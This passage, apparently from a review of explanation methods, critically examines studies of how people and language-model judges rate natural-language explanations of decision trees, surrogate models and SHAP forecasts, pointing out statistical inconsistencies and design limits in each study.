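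None of the repair systems described here has been tested in this way on decision trees, so their success rates may not carry over. The extraction step would still need a language model unless the text followed a template. If the text says only that the petals are "wide", the extractor might record this as "above 1.70" because that makes the sentence true, but a reader who sees only the text can't know that number.

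## Studies with people and with model judges

A program can check whether a text describes a tree correctly, but not whether readers understand the text or make better judgements after reading it. To study these effects, researchers have asked people to rate explanations, answer quiz questions about them, or predict what a classifier will do. Some have given the same tasks to language models instead.

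### A quiz about network alerts

Ziems and colleagues, whose prompt for network alerts appeared earlier, tested in 2023 whether readers could follow the decision tree. A program wrote the quiz questions by working out the range of values each feature can take on a case's path, then asking about a hypothetical value. In their iris example, the path requires a petal width between 0.8 and 1.75 cm, and the flower's petal width is 0.9 cm. Readers must judge whether the outcome would have been the same with a much smaller width, such as 0.5 cm. They can answer true, false or unsure, and the correct answer is false.

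Ten people took the quiz, five with a background in machine learning and five in security. The explanations covered ten randomly chosen samples of network traffic. A template with one sentence per node produced some of the explanations, and GPT-4 wrote the others. Readers averaged 12.4 out of 25 with the template and 17.3 with GPT-4's text.

Guessing "true" or "false" at random would give an average of 12.5, so the template's readers did no better than guessing. They may have often chosen "unsure", which counts as wrong. The template's sentences describe every test on the path, which suggests that readers had trouble understanding the information rather than finding it.

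Ten people is a small group, but the gain may have been quite uniform. The standard deviations are 6.5 for the template, 5.6 for GPT-4 and 12.1 for the two scores added together. The last figure equals the sum of the other two, which happens only if the two scores are perfectly correlated. In that case, nearly everyone gained about five points. However, the two averages sum to 29.7, while the paper gives 30.4 for the combined score, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

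The study had no group that took the quiz without an explanation. Security specialists might answer some questions from what they know about network traffic, so the 17.3 points can't all be attributed to the text. The paper also doesn't describe the order in which people read the two kinds of explanation.

The answer key could also contain errors, because a case that leaves its path can still end at another leaf with the same class, as in the iris tree. A quiz program has to run each changed case through the tree to find the correct answer, and the paper doesn't say whether this one did.

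The same people also rated the explanations as low, medium or high on three qualities. They rated GPT-4's text high for readability 15% more often than they did the template, for use of background knowledge 70% more often, and for overall quality nearly twice as often. Ziems and colleagues conclude that their quiz "correlates strongly" with people's preferences. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, so the quiz and the ratings would favor the same one half the time even if they were unrelated.

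### Ratings of simplified explanations

In 2025, Serafim and colleagues asked 25 people with varying experience of machine learning to compare MAINLE's raw explanations with its simplified ones. Each person saw the explanations for one random combination of dataset and classifier and rated both on four criteria, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Technical jargon:** the explanation was easy to follow without knowing the internal procedures.
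- **Simplicity:** the terms were simple and easy to read.
- **Completeness:** the reader understood the reasons for the decision and didn't miss any information.
- **Conciseness:** all the information was necessary and the explanation couldn't be shorter.

| Criterion | Raw, average | Simplified, average | People who rated raw higher | People who rated simplified higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
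| Technical jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Simplicity | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 3.1 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Conciseness | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The result for simplicity is convincing. If people had no real preference, a split as uneven as 18 to 1 would occur less than once in 10,000 studies. A split like the one for conciseness would occur about once in 24 studies, and one like that for jargon about once in seven, so the evidence on jargon is weak. The split for completeness was 10 to 9, which is as even as possible, so the study doesn't show a difference.

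The paper's abstract claims that simplified explanations are more understandable for non-experts on "all evaluated criteria". The completeness ratings don't support this, and the paper doesn't report non-experts' ratings separately. Serafim and colleagues also report that the simplified text was at least as good as the raw text in 79% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, and by the same count the raw text was at least as good as the simplified text in 46%.

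The criteria favour the simplified text by design. Serafim and colleagues define simple language as using "high" and "low" instead of comparisons with a number, and they count numerical values as jargon. An explanation that gives the iris tree's threshold of 1.70 cm would therefore lose points on both criteria, even though a reader needs the threshold to check the explanation.

None of the four questions is about whether the text accurately describes the surrogate tree or the black box. Raters could have compared the simplified text with the raw one, but no one asked them to look for contradictions, and even a careful comparison would not have revealed an error that both versions shared. For example, a rater could honestly give full marks for simplicity to the MAINLE text that misleadingly calls a sepal width "relatively high".

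Serafim and colleagues conclude that MAINLE makes explanations accessible "while maintaining classification fidelity", but in the next paragraph they leave the effect of simplification on fidelity to future work. They also plan to test whether follow-up questions can make up for information missing from the simplified text. MAINLE's conversation about the iris flower isn't encouraging, because the answer to the user's only follow-up question didn't settle on a class.

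### Legal experts and LORE's rules

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of automated credit decisions would satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the researchers assumed that people must understand a decision to some degree before they can contest it. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

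Each expert played a bank's legal adviser. The bank used a random forest with an accuracy of 81.5% to predict which customers were high risk. It had rejected two applicants, only one of whom was actually high risk. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decisions: a SHAP chart for the applicant, altered applications from the DiCE method that would have been accepted, and a pair of rules from LORE. Only four of the nine experts saw LORE's rules.

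Those four disagreed about the rules. One called them "hardly helpful", another found them "fairly intelligible", and a third thought they were clearer than the other explanations. When rating how well they understood the decision on a five-point scale, they gave answers ranging from "not at all" to "very well". They split evenly on whether an average consumer could understand the rules.

They agreed more about what the rules lacked. They thought the rules didn't adequately explain the reasons for the decision, and none agreed that the rules would let a customer contest it effectively. They also couldn't tell how changes to the applicant's details, other than those LORE suggested, would affect the decision.

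This last complaint fits the way LORE's developers print counterfactual rules, which leave out the conditions the applicant already meets. The experts found this gap without seeing the tree.

One of the experts' suggestions was to add "text in natural language" to LORE's rules. In the interviews, experts generally preferred a combination of text and graphics, and one wanted layers that customers could open for more detail. But the study didn't test a version with added text, so it shows that experts wanted the text, not that it helps. Rewording the two rules also wouldn't tell a customer what happens after changes the rules don't cover.

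Some of the experts asked for a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was lawful, which no surrogate tree can provide. A tree can show that the bank's classifier treats younger applicants differently, but not whether the law allows it.

The experts gave much the same answers about the customer the bank had wrongly rejected as about the other customer. The researchers told them to assume the bank's explanations were truthful, so their answers can show whether they found the rules clear and useful, but not whether experts would notice a false explanation. State and colleagues recruited the experts through their own professional network. They acknowledge that some questions were leading and don't claim that the results apply generally.

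### Model judges that contradict themselves

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so Serafim and colleagues also used four language models as judges. Each model scored 25 pairs of raw and simplified explanations on the same four criteria. In a second experiment, it chose the better text in each pair for each criterion.

The judges nearly always preferred the simplified text for simplicity and conciseness, and three of the four chose it in every pair for jargon. Their verdicts on completeness were much less consistent:

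| Judge | Raw, average score | Simplified, average score | Times it chose raw | Times it chose simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 4.1 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5 | 20 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 24 | 1 |

GPT-4o scored the simplified texts 0.7 points higher for completeness on average, but chose the raw text in 22 of 25 pairs. If it had never given a higher score to the text it rejected, the simplified texts could have led only in the three pairs where it chose them, by at most four points each. Their average lead over all 25 pairs would then have been at most 0.48 points. GPT-4o must therefore have contradicted itself on at least one pair, choosing the raw text but giving the simplified text a higher score.

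Gemini 2.0's preference reversed in the opposite direction to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1 gave both versions the same average score but chose the raw text almost every time in the direct comparison. Only LLaMA 3.2 favoured the same version in both experiments. A direct comparison may make the extra detail in the raw text more noticeable, which could explain the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but not for Gemini.

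Serafim and colleagues' conclusion that the model judges agree with people is fair for simplicity, where both clearly favoured the simplified text. On completeness, however, people split 10 to 9, while individual models ranged from 24 to 1 for the raw text to 20 to 5 against it. The models' combined total of 59 to 41 for the raw text looks moderate only because their strong and opposite preferences partly cancel out.

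A researcher who used only GPT-4o could have reported either result by choosing how to ask the question. Neither result would have shown whether the simplified text omitted a necessary condition, but a program can check this by comparing the text with the tree.

### People and models judge the same flowers

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same task. The black box was a neural network that classified irises as versicolor or virginica with 93% accuracy. For each of six flowers, the judges saw its measurements and the average measurements of both species. They also saw an explanation from LIME, one based on similar flowers, or none. They predicted the species from the explanation and then rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy it was.

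The 38 human judges were mostly researchers and students. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B, a small open model, 38 times each.

People, GPT-4o and Mistral all gave significantly lower ratings when there was no explanation. People's ratings of the two real explanations did not differ significantly on any of the five statements, while GPT-4o's differed significantly on all five and Mistral's on four.

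How closely a model's ratings matched people's depended on the explanation. For LIME, GPT-4o's ratings didn't differ significantly from people's on any of the five statements, but Mistral's differed on four. For the similar flowers, Mistral's ratings didn't differ significantly on any statement, but GPT-4o's differed on four. Researchers who validated GPT-4o on LIME alone might have wrongly trusted its ratings of the other explanations.

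Running GPT-4o 38 times is closer to asking one person the same question 38 times than to asking 38 people. The study reports F statistics, which compare the differences between the three kinds of explanation with the variation among answers about the same kind. For the ratings, F ranged from about 22 to 29 for people and from about 5,000 to 6,000 for GPT-4o, which means that GPT-4o gave almost identical ratings every time. Tests that treat its runs as 38 separate judges therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

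People and GPT-4o also differed on the prediction task. People predicted the species more accurately with either explanation than with none. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't change significantly, although it rated the explanations favorably. Its F value was 1.00, which is what would result if all but one of its 114 sets of predictions had the same accuracy. GPT-4o may have classified the flowers from their measurements, even though the prompt told it to use only the explanation.

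The researchers chose flowers for which both explanations pointed to the right species, so the study can't show whether any judge would notice a false explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can support human evaluation but can't yet replace it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be better judges, but confirming that would require another comparison with people.

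### Good ratings without better decisions

A text can get high ratings and still not help with a decision. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with five experiments and 2,730 judgements. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all the judgements, and no people took part. Both models were prompted to answer as someone with a limited background in machine learning.

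A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and SHAP, rather than a decision tree, calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned the SHAP scores into explanations of up to six bullet points for a lay reader. In an earlier study by the same team, texts from such systems scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

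The experiments tested different uses of the text:

1. **Judging accuracy:** estimate how large the forecast's error is, using four size ranges.
2. **Placebo:** do the same task with the right text, no text, or a text about a different week.
3. **"What if" questions:** predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay similar after changes to its three most influential inputs.
4. **Learning:** study five earlier forecasts, with or without texts, then judge a new one that has no text.
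5. **Spotting unreliable forecasts:** decide whether the inputs look normal enough to trust the forecast.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers also replaced the household's recent electricity use with unrealistic values. The previous week's use became about 51 kWh in the cold months and about 328 kWh in the warm months, when a typical week was about 177 kWh. The table compares judgements with and without the text. Both groups also had the SHAP scores and other details of the forecast.

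| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without text (1–5) | Confidence with text (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Placebo experiment, right text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| "What if" questions | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Learning | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Unrealistic inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

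The text did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, but it may still have had an effect. Accuracy was slightly higher with the text in three of the first four experiments, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough that a useful improvement remains possible. For the "what if" questions, for example, the text might have more than doubled the odds of a correct answer or reduced them by a fifth.

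The evidence on confidence is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the first experiment, confidence rose from 3.33 with only the basic inputs to 3.92 with everything. Most of that rise came from the SHAP scores and the model's performance figures, and the text's contribution wasn't significant. In the placebo experiment, the right text raised confidence significantly, but the text about another week also raised it from 3.81 to 3.90, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

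Confidence and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the right text and the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raises confidence regardless of its content. The results fit this explanation, but the study could have missed a small effect of content.

The clearest result is for the unrealistic inputs, where the models flagged 30% of cases as unreliable without the text and only 15% with it. The text described the SHAP scores for the altered inputs as if nothing were wrong. A similar problem could occur with a surrogate tree, because a fluent and accurate account of a path could discourage a reader from asking whether the tree matches the black box in that region.

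Part of this effect may come from the prompt, which instructed the writer to tell users how much confidence to place in the forecast and supplied performance figures for the model as a whole. One printed text, about a normal week, says "You can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggests a margin of 25 kWh, but the actual error was about 33 kWh. A prompt that didn't ask for reassurance, or that warned about unusual inputs, might have produced a different result. MAINLE's simplified explanations also reassure readers by mentioning the model's confidence.

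Model judges may also give inconsistent results. One condition in the first experiment and one in the second appear to be identical, with the same task, forecasts, instructions and texts. The models judged 39.2% of the 240 cases correctly the first time and 47.9% the second time, although the researchers used the setting meant to make answers repeatable. This gap of almost nine percentage points is larger than any difference the text made in the first four experiments.

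It isn't clear how people would have done. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read a table of SHAP scores, so a text that repeats the table may add little for them. Many lay readers can't read such a table, so they might benefit more from the text. In the quiz on network alerts, people did better with GPT-4's text than with template sentences about the same kind of decisions, which is some evidence for this. Lukassen and colleagues, however, think that people might do worse than the models, because fluent writing may influence them more.

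### What each test can detect

GPT-3.5 wrote that the iris tree classifies a flower as virginica if its petals are longer than 2.45 cm and wider than 1.55 cm. This rule is false, because the width threshold should be 1.70 cm. But the flower in question has petals 4.3 cm long and 2.9 cm wide, so both the false rule and the tree classify it as virginica.

Ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the sentence is short, clear and apparently complete, and readers have no reason to doubt it. Ratings can show whether people find a text readable, whether they feel something is missing, and which of two versions they prefer. This is useful to know because people may ignore a text they find tedious. But *Beyond satisfaction*, a 2025 paper that Lukassen and colleagues cite, found that people were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones.

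A quiz can reveal the mistake if it asks about a value where the tree and the false rule disagree. If the width fell to 0.5 cm, the tree would predict versicolor, and a reader who trusted the false rule would get the question right because they would also expect the class to change. At 1.6 cm, the tree still predicts versicolor but the false rule gives virginica, so the reader would get it wrong. A quiz about a tree should therefore include values just on either side of each threshold, whereas the example from Ziems and colleagues uses a value well outside the range.

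A wrong quiz answer could mean that the text is false, that it is too vague, or that the reader misunderstood it. A program can check the text against the tree to find out whether it is false. Giving the quiz to a group without the explanation would show how much readers already knew. Researchers could also give some readers a text with one threshold deliberately changed. If the ratings stayed the same while the quiz scores fell, the ratings would be insensitive to that kind of error.

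Prediction tasks can also ask readers what the black box will do. This is closest to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know, but it combines the errors of the tree and the text with the reader's own. Researchers could separate some of these errors by scoring each prediction against both the tree and the black box. For example, a reader might expect "grant" when the bank's classifier gives "deny". If the tree gives "grant", the surrogate has failed. If the tree also gives "deny", the error came from the text or the reader.

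None of these studies scored predictions in both ways. Ziems and colleagues explained a tree that was itself the classifier, so they had no black box to compare it with. Serafim and colleagues had a black box, a surrogate tree and two versions of the text, but they only asked their 25 participants for ratings.
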